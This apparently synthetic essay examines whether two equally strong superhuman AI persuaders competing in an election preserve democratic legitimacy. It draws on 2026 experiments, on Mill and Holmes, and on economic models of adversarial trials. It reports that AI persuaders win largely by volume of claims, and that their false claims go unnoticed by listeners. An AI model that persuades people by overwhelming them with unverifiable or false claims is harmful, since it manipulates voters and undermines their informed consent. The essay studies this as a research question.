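# Whether balanced competition among superhuman persuaders preserves democratic legitimacy

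## What superhuman persuasion is, and what it would mean for both sides to have it

A superhuman persuader is an AI system that changes people's attitudes or choices more than the best human persuaders do under the same conditions. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reports that campaigns in the 2026 US midterm elections experimented with AI texting to hear from more voters and sometimes to persuade them. Suppose two campaigns in the same election have equally strong superhuman persuaders that address the same electorate. The question is whether the result would still have democratic legitimacy, meaning that citizens have reason to accept it because of how it came about.

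On one view, rivalry protects voters because each side has a motive to expose the other's errors, as people expect in open debate and jury trials. Some critics answer that voters are still being manipulated if both sides do it. Others doubt that the two sides can stay equal, and expect the side with more money or better access to AI to win. Judging between these views requires knowing what "equally strong" means, what separates manipulation from ordinary persuasion, and what a voter could lose. It also requires knowing how strong AI persuaders actually are, and there has been good experimental evidence on that since 2026.

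### Equality in skill, reach and rules

Competition between persuaders is balanced when the opposing sides have equally skilled persuaders, reach the same number of voters, and face the same rules. Two campaigns that rent the same AI model have equally skilled persuaders, but their reach is unequal if one can pay for conversations with 400,000 voters and the other for 100,000. If the law requires political parties to tell voters they are talking to a machine, but doesn't require this of an outside group supporting a candidate, the rules differ even when skill and reach are equal.

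*Artificial Influence* (Burtell and Woodside, 2023), an early analysis of persuasive AI, lists four things that could shift what it calls the balance of persuasive power: AI expertise, money, personal data and regulatory barriers. Expertise and data mostly affect skill, money mostly buys reach, and regulatory barriers are a difference in rules. One advantage can also substitute for another. If a company sells persuasion as a service, a campaign may need only money. In-house experts become more valuable when regulation keeps such services off the market, and a ban on commercial use may give the advantage to states or criminals.

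Even if two campaigns reach equal numbers of voters, many voters may hear only one side. If each campaign picks half of all voters at random, independently of the other, a quarter of the electorate will hear from both campaigns, a quarter from neither, and half from only one. Two-thirds of the people reached would then have heard one superhuman persuader and no reply from the other side. Real campaigns do not pick voters at random, so the overlap could be larger or smaller.

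### Persuasion and manipulation

Persuasion is any communication meant to change what someone believes or does, whether by good reasons or not. Manipulation is influence that bypasses a person's judgment or exploits its weaknesses. Some writers use "persuasion" more narrowly. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, reserves the word for changing minds through reasons that people can inspect and reject, and treats manipulation, which deceives them, as separate.

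Philosophers have no agreed definition of manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) groups most proposals by whether they define it as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure, and each kind has trouble with some cases. If manipulation must bypass reasoning completely, as people imagine subliminal advertising does, then a guilt trip doesn't count, because the target still deliberates. If it must be hidden, nagging and peer pressure don't count, because they are obvious to the target.

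Political theorists face the same problem. Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, discusses Robert Goodin's influential definition of manipulation as power exercised deceptively and against the target's "putative will", the decision the target would otherwise have made. Noggle's counterexample is the "Daisy" advertisement from the 1964 US presidential election, which showed a small child counting flowers just before a nuclear explosion and insinuated that Barry Goldwater was likely to start a nuclear war. People often cite it as a model case of manipulation, yet it is hard to say what was deceptive about its appeal to fear. A definition based on exploiting weaknesses covers the Daisy advertisement, the guilt trip and the hidden influence, but it requires someone to decide which responses are weaknesses, and fear of nuclear war is not obviously one.

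Manipulation in an election is hardest to identify when the information is accurate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that even purely factual messages may manipulate through the choice of which facts to present. But every campaign selects facts, so if selection alone were manipulative, all campaigning would be. It seems more reasonable to call selection manipulative when it persuades voters only because they do not realise what is missing.

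The distinction matters because democratic legitimacy depends on consent, which elections are supposed to express. On Noggle's account, manipulation appears to undermine that consent, whereas a voter who changes her mind after hearing a good argument still gives it.

### What it takes for a voter's judgment to stay intact

There are at least three ways to check whether a campaign has left a voter's judgment intact. Her vote is independent if she would have voted the same way without any persuaders. It is informed if she would vote the same way knowing the relevant facts. It is stable if it would not change if one of the persuaders were somewhat stronger.

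These can conflict, as they do for Ruth, an invented voter choosing between two candidates for mayor, Adler and Brandt. On a scale from 0 (certain to vote for Brandt) to 100 (certain to vote for Adler), she starts at 60, mostly because she wrongly thinks that Adler has found the money for a cut in bus fares. The city auditor has published figures showing that the cut would close Ruth's own bus route, and if she had read them she would be at 40. Both campaigns' AI systems now talk to her. Adler's moves her up by 12 points, Brandt's moves her down by 12, and neither mentions the auditor's figures. Ruth ends at 60 and votes for Adler. Her vote is independent, because she would have cast it anyway, but it is not informed, because she still believes that Adler has found the money and doesn't know that she would lose her bus route.

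Suppose instead that Brandt's system tells Ruth about the auditor's figures and Adler's has no good answer. She drops to 42 and votes for Brandt. Her vote is informed but not independent, yet it is hard to see what is wrong with it, since campaigns are partly meant to inform voters. Independence alone is therefore a poor test of a campaign, because every voter who learned something decisive would fail it. Goodin's "putative will" is close to the independence standard, and his definition avoids this problem only because it also requires deception.

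Even when the persuaders' pushes cancel, stability depends on how hard they push. In the first version of the story, Brandt's system would have to move Ruth more than 22 points, nearly twice its actual 12, to carry her past 50 and change her vote. If each system instead moved her 40 points, she would still end at 60, but a Brandt system only a quarter stronger would bring her to 50. If the pushes simply add up, with *p* points each way and a voter who ends up *m* points from the dividing line, one side needs a relative edge of more than *m*/*p* to flip her. For Ruth, that threshold is 10/12, or 83%, in the first case and 10/40, or 25%, in the second. So as persuaders on both sides get stronger, smaller relative differences between them decide votes, though this wouldn't show in where voters end up while the balance held.

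The informed and stable standards have weaknesses too. The informed standard requires someone to decide which facts are relevant, and Ruth might know all about her bus route and still care more about fares for everyone else. The stable standard is unfair to undecided voters, because a voter at 51 would flip under the slightest pressure in any election, with or without AI, so an unstable vote signals a problem only if the persuaders made it unstable.

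### How far AI out-persuades experts

The most direct evidence that superhuman persuaders exist, in at least one setting, comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). The team, from the University of Oxford, the UK government's AI Security Institute and other institutions, ran four experiments comprising 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. They first posted the paper in June 2026 as *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, and later revised it and added a follow-up survey.

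In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with one of ten UK policy positions, held a text conversation with a partner who argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. Each rating was the average of three items on a 0 to 100 scale. The partner was either a human or an AI model, and the researchers did not tell participants which. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The persuasive effect is the difference in final attitude between participants who talked to a persuader and the control group, adjusted for initial attitudes. The AI persuaders were models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, and the researchers instructed all of them to rely on information, the strategy that had worked best in earlier research.

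The human persuaders were much stronger than in most such studies. They included 132 ordinary people, 87 people who had got through a four-round online persuasion tournament, and 56 debaters of world-championship standard. The debaters chose their issues, researched them in advance, practised on real participants for about an hour and a half, and competed for cash bonuses of £1,000. For the second experiment, 43 of them returned and received a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, see which of their own conversations had persuaded people, and read what the AI would have written in their place. The third experiment brought in 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had each held a median of about 10,000 conversations.

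The AI was more persuasive than every one of these groups. Across the first two experiments, it moved attitudes by 13.9 points on average. The canvassers moved them by 6.9 points, 5.9 fewer than the AI in the same comparison. Elite debaters moved them by 6.0 points less than the AI before coaching and 4.1 points less after it. No individual human persuader exceeded the AI, and the estimated spread in skill among them was small, with a standard deviation of about 0.7 points across the pooled groups.

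In the second experiment, the researchers also tested an AI with shorter messages and slower replies, to match the debaters. These limits removed its advantage over the coached humans.

| Persuader | Words per message | Delay before replying | Points below unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite debaters | 54 | 95 seconds | 6.0 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 59 | 110 seconds | 4.1 |
| AI held to human speed and length | 55 | 92 seconds | 4.2 |
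| Unrestricted AI | 294 | under 1 second | – |

The AI can still be called superhuman even though it only tied with experts once the conditions were the same, because speed is part of the skill. No human can type 300 good words in under a second, and a campaign that uses AI has no reason to slow it down. The handicap also shows how much a difference in rules could matter. If a limit on message length and speed applied to only one side, that side would lose about 4 points per conversation, even if both used the same model.

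A fourth experiment measured donations instead of opinions. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from the same firm, which had raised £824,297 for that charity in earlier years. Compared with the control group, the AI raised donations by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence, a gap of 14.7 pence. The first version of the paper put the gap at 10.8 pence, and that figure still circulates, for instance in the newsletter *Import AI 462* (Clark, 2026), which presented the findings under the heading "superpersuasion".

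### Why it works, and whether it counts as manipulation

Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the AI's advantage to the number of claims it makes. Unrestricted AI made about 37 fact-checkable claims per conversation, and the handicapped AI made about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. After controlling for the number of claims, the researchers found no detectable difference between human and AI persuaders. Slowing the AI down lowered participants' ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned by nearly 12 points each, about twice the drop in their ratings of how understood they felt and how much they enjoyed the conversation. Human persuaders who said they had relied on stories, shared values or sympathetic listening did no better than those who said they had relied on facts.

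The claims did not need to be true to persuade people. The number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well than the total number did, and accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally strongly associated with the effect. Participants mostly could not tell true claims from false ones. The share of a partner's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with the participant's sense that the partner had "lied or made things up". False claims were also as strongly associated as true ones with participants' feeling that they had learned a lot. Some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate.

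These are correlations. The experimenters varied speed and length, and the number of claims changed along with them, so the evidence that additional claims cause the persuasion is strong but indirect. The paper offers three possible explanations of why more claims persuade more, but the experiments cannot determine which is right, and the explanations have quite different implications for manipulation. Each claim may add a little weight of its own. A longer list may be more likely to contain the one argument that a particular person finds convincing. Or people may treat the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong, without weighing any of them. Persuasion that works in this last way would fit the definition of manipulation well, since it exploits a shortcut in judgment. The other two look more like ordinary persuasion, provided that the claims are true.

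Simon's test, whether people can inspect the reasons, has no clear result here either. Every claim was on the screen, but 37 claims in a conversation of typical length, about 14 minutes, is about one every 23 seconds, and few people could check them at that rate.

### How long the effect lasts

In September 2026, 2,782 people from the first three experiments rated their attitudes again, between 5 and 10 months after their conversations. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points immediately after the conversations to 1.9 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.4 to 3.3. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. In a separate check about four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on a new decision to give.

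The loss of about six-sevenths of the AI's effect could suggest weakness, but a single chat still had a detectable effect on people's opinions most of a year later, while the expert humans' efforts did not. For elections, the gap between measurements matters more. Campaigns can talk to voters repeatedly, including in the last days before a vote. The survey took no measurements between the first day and the fifth month, so we don't know how much of the 12.9-point effect would remain on a polling day one or two weeks away. The experiments also didn't test whether repeated conversations sustain the effect.

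### What "superhuman" does and does not mean

Superhuman here means more persuasive than human experts, not irresistible. With the average effect of 13.9 points, someone whose support for a policy began at 30 out of 100 would end near 44, less opposed but still opposed. Hackenburg gave a talk on this research in March 2026, *Can AI Out-Argue a World Champion?*, subtitled "The Science of Superhuman Persuasion", and "superhuman" is accurate there if it means only a comparison with humans.

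The comparison also covers only one kind of persuasion. The participants were paid volunteers from an online survey panel, and people who would never sign up for such a conversation may react differently. The conversations took place in text, between strangers. A politician giving a speech or a friend talking in person might be more persuasive than a debater typing in a chat window. Outside a paid study, it would also be difficult to get people to talk for 14 minutes, and Simon thinks getting people's attention is harder than persuading them once they are listening.

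In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, written for the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) defines persuasion more broadly, to include mass persuasion, relationship-building and the invention of new ideologies. Linch reserves "genuinely superhuman" for systems meaningfully better, in several important respects, than people such as Bill Clinton in a face-to-face political discussion. By that measure, Linch places today's AI somewhere between the median person and the median professional. This is consistent with the experiments, which Linch accepts as sound within their setting. The estimate rests mainly on an impression that AI has had little visible effect on the world so far. That is weaker evidence than a randomised trial, but it concerns persuasion outside the lab, which the experiments did not measure.

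Changing people's attitudes is also different from changing their votes. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), a separate study of 14,779 British adults, found that AI conversations made people more likely to sign a real petition, by 12.8 percentage points on average in a first experiment and 19.7 in a second. But the versions of the AI that changed attitudes most did not produce the most signatures, and the two effects were almost uncorrelated. Providing information had the largest effect on opinions and the smallest on signing. The conversations mainly changed the opinions of people who did not already support the cause, but mainly increased signing among people who did. A campaign whose AI was more persuasive in the attitude experiments might therefore have no advantage in getting its supporters to vote.

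The most relevant limit for balanced competition is that each participant heard only one persuader at a time, so the 13.9 points measure persuasion without an opponent. Results can look quite different when someone argues the other side. In *This House Debates AI*, an older model, Llama 3.1 405B, won 51.2% of 100 Oxford-style debates against 20 experienced human debaters, as judged by independent raters. That model was weaker and the measure was different, so we can't tell from these two results how much an opponent changes the effect, but they do show that a large effect on listeners who hear one side cannot be assumed for listeners who hear both.

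## The case that open competition protects voters

The idea that people are safer hearing two partisans than one is much older than AI. It is usually called the marketplace of ideas, the doctrine that free competition between views serves truth or voters better than selection by any authority. Applied to superhuman persuaders, it implies that if a powerful AI argues for one candidate, the remedy is an equally powerful AI arguing for the other.

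Defenders of open competition often treat three separate arguments as one. The truth argument is that competition makes true views more likely to win. The censor argument is that we can't trust anyone to do better by choosing what others may hear. The entitlement argument is that adults have a right to hear both sides and decide for themselves. Only the truth argument depends on truth having some advantage over falsehood, so the other two might still hold even if persuaders became so skilled that this advantage disappeared.

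### What Mill, Holmes and Brandeis claimed for truth

John Stuart Mill argues in *On Liberty* (1859) that silencing a true opinion leaves people in error, while silencing a false one deprives them of the clearer understanding that comes from defending the truth against a challenge, so they end up holding the truth as a "dead dogma". Most often, he thinks, rival opinions each contain part of the truth, and people get the missing part only when the two collide. Many election disputes fit this last case. Ruth, the invented voter whose bus route was at stake, needed to hear how Adler's fare cut would help passengers and how it would affect her bus service, and two one-sided campaigns could have told her both.

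Mill relies on people's ability to correct their mistakes through discussion and experience, provided that the relevant facts and arguments reach them, even though he reckons that ninety-nine people in a hundred are incapable of judging any question that isn't self-evident. He also doesn't think truth is naturally strong. He calls the saying that truth always triumphs over persecution a "pleasant falsehood" and lists religious movements that rulers successfully put down. He thinks truth's real advantage is that people keep rediscovering it over the ages until it appears at a favourable time. That passage is about persecution rather than open debate, but an advantage that takes ages to work is little help in an election campaign.

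Mill argues that opposing views get their due only if people defend them with "equal talent and energy", which is close to requiring equally skilled persuaders. He thinks open debate mainly benefits the "calmer and more disinterested bystander", since committed partisans may reject a truth more violently because an opponent stated it. On his account, balanced competition should therefore help undecided voters most.

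John Stuart Mill wants people to hear arguments from those who sincerely believe them, so that they meet each case in its most persuasive form. Where a view has no living defenders, he recommends inventing the best case that a skilled devil's advocate could make. An AI that out-persuades elite debaters seems well suited to that job, even though it is doubtful that a campaign's AI believes anything it argues.

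The comparison of public debate to a market comes from Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes, in a 1919 dissent excerpted in the National Constitution Center's *Abrams v. United States*. The US Supreme Court had upheld twenty-year prison sentences for Russian immigrants who circulated leaflets against American military intervention in Russia. Holmes wrote that the best test of truth is a thought's power "to get itself accepted in the competition of the market". *Marketplace of Ideas*, a reference article on the doctrine, calls this a more careful claim than John Milton's rhetorical question about whether truth had ever lost in a free and open encounter. Holmes did not say that truth always or even usually wins, and the best available test may still be a poor one.

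We can measure how good competition is as a test of truth by the probability *q* that a true case beats a false one when the persuaders are equally skilled. Someone with no prior opinion who learns which case won should be *q* confident that the winner is true, so a win is strong evidence if *q* is 0.9 and no evidence if it is 0.5. If the persuaders are not equally skilled, a win may only show which side had the better one. But equal skill does not determine *q*, which could rise as both persuaders get better at exposing errors, or fall towards 0.5 as both get better at making false cases look true.

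Justice Louis Brandeis, who had joined Holmes's dissent, added a condition about time in his 1927 concurrence in *Whitney v. California*, excerpted by the National Constitution Center. The case concerned a woman convicted after helping to organise a branch of the Communist Party. Brandeis wrote that if there is time to expose falsehoods through discussion, the remedy is "more speech, not enforced silence". A false claim made the night before an election may leave no time for a reply. Superhuman persuaders on both sides could help, because a system that answers in under a second and can hold thousands of conversations at once needs far less time to respond than a human campaign does. Voters would still have to be willing to have another conversation. Brandeis wanted willing listeners too, and he called public discussion a political duty and an "inert people" the greatest menace to freedom.

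### Why the distrust of censors survives

Mill's argument against silencing opinions gives a reason not to let an official panel decide which claims reach voters, even if it could identify true claims more reliably than *q*. He argues that silencing an opinion on everyone's behalf assumes one's own infallibility. He considers the objection that governments act on fallible judgment all the time, when they levy taxes or go to war. He replies that we may act on an opinion because it has survived every opportunity to refute it, but we may not assume that it is true in order to prevent its refutation. A panel that blocks claims also blocks the arguments that might have revealed its mistakes, so nobody can be confident of its reliability for long. Elections add a further problem, because the officials who appoint the panel may be candidates themselves.

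The case for open competition doesn't depend on speech being weak. Holmes gives doubt about one's own premises as a reason to tolerate opposition, and that reason applies however persuasive the opponent is. He also suggests that a government may tolerate speech because it thinks the speech impotent, and he dismissed the leaflets in *Abrams* as "poor and puny anonymities", but no one could say that of a superhuman persuader. Powerful persuaders may strengthen the argument against censors, because a government that could silence only its opponents' AI would gain much more than one that could only seize their leaflets.

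The argument has two limits, though. First, it counts only against rules that choose between opinions, and many possible rules do not. A law could cap the length of AI messages for both campaigns, or require both to disclose that a voter is talking to a machine, without anyone deciding which claims are true. Second, even if censorship would be worse than open competition, open competition could still leave most voters misinformed.

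### What adults are entitled to hear

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon gave the entitlement argument its best-known modern form in a 1972 article, *A Theory of Freedom of Expression*. He argued that a government may not restrict speech on the grounds that it will lead people to form false beliefs, because any justification for a restriction must treat the audience as autonomous and therefore responsible for what they believe. His argument does not depend on truth prevailing in open debate.

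In *Why Not Base Free Speech on Autonomy or Democracy?* (2011), Scanlon calls his earlier appeal to autonomy a mistake, partly because the word has too many meanings and partly because the principle was implausibly broad. If listeners were responsible for everything they came to believe, the state could not justify a law against false advertising by pointing out that it misleads people. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith (2026) still draws on the 1972 article to connect his own account of tolerance to autonomy-based arguments for free expression, though he acknowledges that Scanlon has mostly disowned it.

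For political speech, Scanlon keeps the rule but gives two different reasons for it. The first is that citizens have an important interest in making up their own minds about political questions. The second is that a government that could suppress speech because it might mislead them would threaten that interest. The second reason is essentially the censor argument, so the revised entitlement argument now partly depends on it.

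The 1972 version holds voters responsible for their beliefs however skilled the speaker is, so it survives superhuman persuasion, but it cannot distinguish a voter who weighed good arguments from one whose judgment a persuader had exploited. The revised version can, because its test is whether voters are in a good position to make up their minds. Scanlon accepts that exposure to some speech could leave people in a worse position, and that speakers' interest in access to a public forum can conflict with the audience's interest in freedom from "noise". Two AI persuaders making 37 factual claims each, the average in the experiments on single conversations, would leave a voter with 74 claims to assess, which might well be noise. That would not by itself justify letting the government choose which claims she hears, because giving it that power would still be dangerous.

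So both arguments can justify letting the two campaigns use their persuaders, but neither shows that the votes cast afterwards are informed, or that they don't depend on one persuader being slightly stronger. To show this, a defender of open competition needs either the truth argument or evidence about how AI persuades.

### The optimistic case about AI

In *Language models are persuasive*, the psychologist Tom Stafford (2025) takes an encouraging view of that evidence. He discusses two studies from December 2025. Lin and colleagues tested AI conversations about elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. In the US experiment, during the 2024 contest between Trump and Harris, people's attitudes shifted slightly. The strategies the AI used most were politeness and evidence, partly because the researchers had told it to argue respectfully. Hackenburg and colleagues compared strategies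 directly, so their study is more informative about which ones work. Giving facts and evidence worked better than psychological techniques such as moral reframing, which recasts a policy in terms of the listener's own values. Tailoring messages to the individual added little.

Stafford takes this to mean that AI persuades people as other people do, by giving them reasons. He also expects that anyone persuaded in one direction will soon meet persuasion in the other, especially during an election. He denied that the models were anything like superhuman, a judgment that no longer holds after the experiments of 2026. But those experiments fit his explanation quite well, since the AI lost its advantage over coached debaters when it had to write as briefly and slowly as they did.

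His claim that truth will have the advantage is harder to defend. He argues that persuasion has to fit reality, and that people will stop trusting models that lie to them. Yet he reports that in the Hackenburg study, accuracy made no difference to persuasive effect, and telling models to persuade regardless of the truth did not make them more persuasive. It is reassuring that a campaign gained nothing by instructing its AI to lie, but it gained nothing from accuracy either. Since listeners mostly fail to notice inaccurate claims, they are unlikely to learn from the conversation which systems to distrust, and would have to hear it from journalists, fact-checkers or the other side's persuader. If they learned only that political AI is unreliable in general, honest campaigns would lose trust along with dishonest ones.

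Stafford compares AI to books, which people have long been able to fill with lies, and he thinks societies can deal with it using the tools they already use against spin doctors and conspiracy theorists. Modern campaigns rely heavily on slogans and short advertisements that voters cannot question. The "Daisy" advertisement gave viewers no evidence about Goldwater's nuclear policy, whereas a voter talking to an AI can at least ask for some. AI conversations could therefore easily leave voters better informed than the campaigning they replace. They could still be worse for stability, because both sides would be pushing harder, even if all their arguments were good ones.

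AI also makes advocacy cheap, which could help poor campaigns. Suppose 100,000 people can vote, one campaign has £20,000, and the other has £200,000. If a conversation with a paid canvasser costs £10, the campaigns can afford 2,000 and 20,000 conversations, so most voters hear from neither and the richer campaign reaches ten times as many people. If an AI conversation costs 10 pence, the poorer campaign can talk to every voter twice. The richer one can talk to every voter twenty times, but it can no longer reach more people. How much poor campaigns gain therefore depends on how much the later conversations add, which the experiments on single conversations cannot measure.

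Simon, in *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, gives different reasons for thinking the alarm is overstated. He compares it to the panic over Cambridge Analytica, a firm that was thought to sway voters with personalised advertisements until later research largely debunked the claim. Political views are hard to change, and people avoid or discount messages from sources they distrust. These are good reasons to doubt that AI will swing elections in the near future. They support the marketplace of ideas much less, because a voter who ignores persuaders she distrusts also ignores their corrections. Simon worries more that people will lose trust in elections because they believe politicians are using AI to meddle in them, even if such meddling is rare. Giving both campaigns equally persuasive AI would not obviously prevent this, and might make voters more suspicious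 than if only one campaign had it.

### What the truth argument needs

Competition favours truth among voters only if at least three conditions hold. Voters must be able to tell a better case from a worse one at least some of the time. They must hear both sides. Entry must also be open, so that a true view doesn't go unheard because nobody could afford to argue for it.

Legal scholars and philosophers have attacked all of these. Ingber (1984), in *The Marketplace of Ideas*, argues that the doctrine assumes a kind of rational decision-making that is implausible in modern society. *The real marketplace of ideas* (1996) argues that public debate often consists of bad logic and bad evidence, and that research on small groups and collective decisions casts grave doubt on whether it can maximise truth.

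The best reply is that voters need only do slightly better than chance. Under Condorcet's jury theorem, if 10,001 people vote independently and each has a 51% chance of choosing the better candidate, the majority will choose correctly about 98% of the time. The truth argument could therefore hold even if individual voters were often irrational. But the calculation assumes that voters make their mistakes independently, which is much less plausible when they have all been talking to the same two AI systems. If one system has a misleading argument that works on most people, a larger electorate does not protect against it.

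The philosopher Alvin Goldman and the economist James Cox made a different objection in *Speech, Truth, and the Free Market for Ideas* (1996). Even a perfectly competitive market is efficient only at giving people what they want, so a market in ideas will produce true beliefs only if people want truth enough. Voters may not want it enough, since a single vote almost never decides an election and someone who votes on a false belief rarely suffers personally as a result.

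A defender can answer that voters don't have to ask for corrections. Brandt's campaign has a reason to tell Ruth that Adler's fare cut would close her bus route, even if she isn't curious about it. This distinguishes elections from ordinary markets and is probably the strongest part of the truth argument. But it works only when a correction wins more votes than anything else the campaign could say. If persuasion depends mainly on the number of claims, Brandt's system might do better to make 37 claims of its own than to refute Adler's. Neither campaign has any reason to mention a fact that hurts them both, either. Economists have used formal models of rival persuaders to work out when such incentives do bring out the truth.

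Getting voters to hear both sides is a more practical problem. Mill says there is always hope when people are "forced to listen to both sides", but freedom of speech only guarantees that both sides may speak. Even when campaigns have equal reach, many voters can end up hearing only one of them, and private conversations make this worse. A campaign can watch its opponent's television advertisements and answer them in public, but it cannot see what the opponent's AI told a voter on her phone. Its own AI could ask her what she had heard, or rebut the arguments she had probably heard, but only if she agreed to talk to it.

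On open entry, Ingber argues that the existing market is severely skewed towards an entrenched power structure. Cheap AI advocacy partly answers this objection. Defenders of open competition can also cite his conclusion that the reforms meant to correct the skew are equally flawed, which brings them back to the censor argument.

American law makes the problem harder to fix. *The Worst Test of Truth*, an article in the *Tulane Law Review*, argues that courts have misunderstood economic markets and so drawn the wrong lesson from them about regulating speech. One result is the principle that the law should not try to equalise the strength of competing speakers. The Supreme Court relied on it in *Citizens United v. Federal Election Commission* to strike down restrictions on corporate political spending. Defenders of that principle can say that a government with the power to equalise speakers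 could abuse it, much as a censor could. But Mill thought that unless both sides had "equal talent and energy", one was sure to get less than its due.

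## The case from courtroom trials and structured debate

Trials in Britain and the United States come closer than elections to giving both sides what Mill wanted. In this adversarial process, each side has an advocate whose job is to win, and a judge or jury with no stake in the outcome decides under fixed rules. In the inquisitorial process, more common in continental Europe, the judge directs the investigation. Defenders of adversarial trials claim that two partisans help a neutral decision-maker more than one impartial investigator would. If that is true of lawyers, it may also be true of two superhuman persuaders arguing in front of a voter.

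### Why a judge might need two partisans

In a 1958 report written with the lawyer John Randall, the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller argued that a judge who had to investigate a dispute without advocates would make up his mind too soon. The judge needs some theory of the case to know which facts to look for, and he will usually take it from cases he has seen before. Once he has it, he notices the evidence that fits and gives less attention to the rest, even if he is honest and hard-working. Two advocates prevent this by keeping two interpretations under consideration until all the evidence is in. They have to be committed, because a half-hearted advocate would give up as soon as the case looked weak, which is when the judge is most likely to have missed something.

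This is a claim about psychology, and for a long time nobody tested it. Damaska notes in *Presentation of Evidence and Factfinding Precision* that people had argued about adversarial factfinding for at least a century, but had relied on impressions and intuition until shortly before he wrote. The claim is still plausible for voters. Many of them judge candidates quickly by party, and a persuader that argued well for the other candidate might lead them to reconsider.

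### Why paying two partisans gets more evidence

Fuller's argument is about how a judge weighs evidence, but someone has to find the evidence first. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) showed that it can be cheaper to pay two people to win for opposing sides than to pay one person to investigate both. This result assumes that the employer cannot see how hard anyone has searched and can pay only according to the final decision.

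In an invented example, a city has to decide whether to raise bus fares, cut them or leave them alone. Searching for evidence for a rise and searching for evidence for a cut each cost £100 worth of effort and succeed 40% of the time. The city will change the fare if evidence turns up on only one side, and leave it alone if evidence turns up on both sides or neither.

Suppose the city hires one neutral investigator, who hands over whatever he finds. It has to pay him a bonus when the fare changes, since a bonus for no change would reward him for doing nothing. He gets the bonus 40% of the time if he searches on one side, but only 48% of the time if he searches on both, because his two findings sometimes cancel out. The second search adds 8 percentage points to his chances, so he will do it only if the bonus is at least £1,250. The city then expects to pay £600 for £200 worth of work. If each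 search succeeded half the time or more, no bonus would be large enough to make him search both sides.

Now suppose the city hires one advocate for a rise and another for a cut, and pays each only for winning. An advocate wins if she finds something and her opponent doesn't, which happens 24% of the time when both search. She never wins without searching. A bonus of about £417 is enough to make both search, and the city expects to pay £200 in total, exactly what the work costs. *Partisan Advocates*, a later paper, extends this approach to contracts that depend on the information provided as well as on the decision, and also finds that partisans cost less than impartial agents.

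Campaigns already work under a similar scheme, because they get little unless they win. Brandt's campaign has a stronger reason than any neutral official to search the auditor's figures for problems with Adler's fare cut. But the example depends on an advocate without evidence never winning. If she could win just as often by inventing evidence, no bonus for winning would make her search. False claims seem to persuade people about as well as true ones, so a campaign's incentive to look for real evidence may be weak.

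### How a naive jury can reach the right verdict

A jury also has to draw the right conclusion from evidence that the partisans have selected to help themselves. Froeb and Kobayashi (1996), in *Naive, Biased, Yet Bayesian*, argue that a jury can do this even if it is prejudiced and doesn't realise that the evidence is selective.

*Strategic behavior at trial* (Botelho, 2001) describes a model in which a trial is a coin-flipping experiment. The defendant's true degree of liability is the probability *p* that a coin lands heads. Both parties know *p*, but the jury doesn't. Each party pays for its own flips, and the plaintiff shows the jury only heads while the defendant shows it only tails. The jury treats everything it sees as a random sample and combines it with its prior beliefs to estimate *p*.

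Suppose that *p* is 80%, each flip costs £10, and the defendant must pay £12,500 multiplied by the jury's estimate. The jury then reaches the truth as follows:

1. Evidence is cheaper for the side with the better case. The plaintiff needs 1.25 flips on average to get a head, so a head costs £12.50. The defendant needs five flips to get a tail, so a tail costs £50.
2. Each side adds evidence until the next piece would cost more than it is worth. If the jury's tally is *H* heads and *T* tails, one more head raises the award by about £12,500 × *T*/(*H* + *T*)², and one more tail lowers it by about £12,500 × *H*/(*H* + *T*)².
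3. These amounts equal £12.50 and £50 when the tally is 160 heads and 40 tails. The jury's estimate is therefore 160/200, or 80%. For any value of *p*, the ratio of heads to tails settles at *p* to 1 − *p*, so the estimate equals *p*.
4. Prejudice changes how much each side presents but not the result. A jury that starts out as if it had already seen 5 heads and 20 tails has an initial estimate of 20%. The plaintiff responds with 155 heads and the defendant with only 20 tails, and the tally is again 160 to 40.

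The jury gets the right answer without understanding why, because the amount of evidence from each side reflects how hard that evidence was to find.

This works only if both parties choose to present something. If the jury started with the equivalent of 60 tails and no heads, the defendant would have no reason to add more, and the plaintiff would stop when the estimate reached about 76%. In a model where people decide whether to go to court, Farmer and Pecorino's *Does jury bias matter?* (2000) also found that strong prejudice worsens the quality of the cases they file. Botelho reports that Farmer and Pecorino also showed that if bias multiplies the jury's estimate instead of adding to it, competition doesn't remove the bias and may increase it. That is a problem for elections, because a committed partisan may discount everything the other side presents, however much there is.

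### When false evidence costs nothing

The jury in Froeb and Kobayashi's model cannot see which coin flips the parties left out, but, as Botelho points out, it can verify the flips they present, so neither party can fabricate evidence. If they could, the tally would still depend on what each side's evidence cost, but those costs would no longer depend only on the truth.

In the example, if either side could fake a flip for £25, the defendant would fake tails at half the price of real ones, while the plaintiff would keep using real heads. The estimate would fall from 80% to 67%. If a fake cost less than £10, both sides would use fakes and the estimate would be 50%, whatever the value of *p*. If fakes were free, neither side would have a reason to stop, and the result would depend on how many each could show the jury. With 1,000 invented heads and 500 invented tails, the estimate would be about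 67% even if the coin always landed tails.

AI persuaders come closer than human advocates to arguing false claims as easily as true ones. An AI can produce either equally quickly, and listeners rarely notice the difference. If both sides made equal numbers of false claims, the balance between them would not help voters tell who was right.

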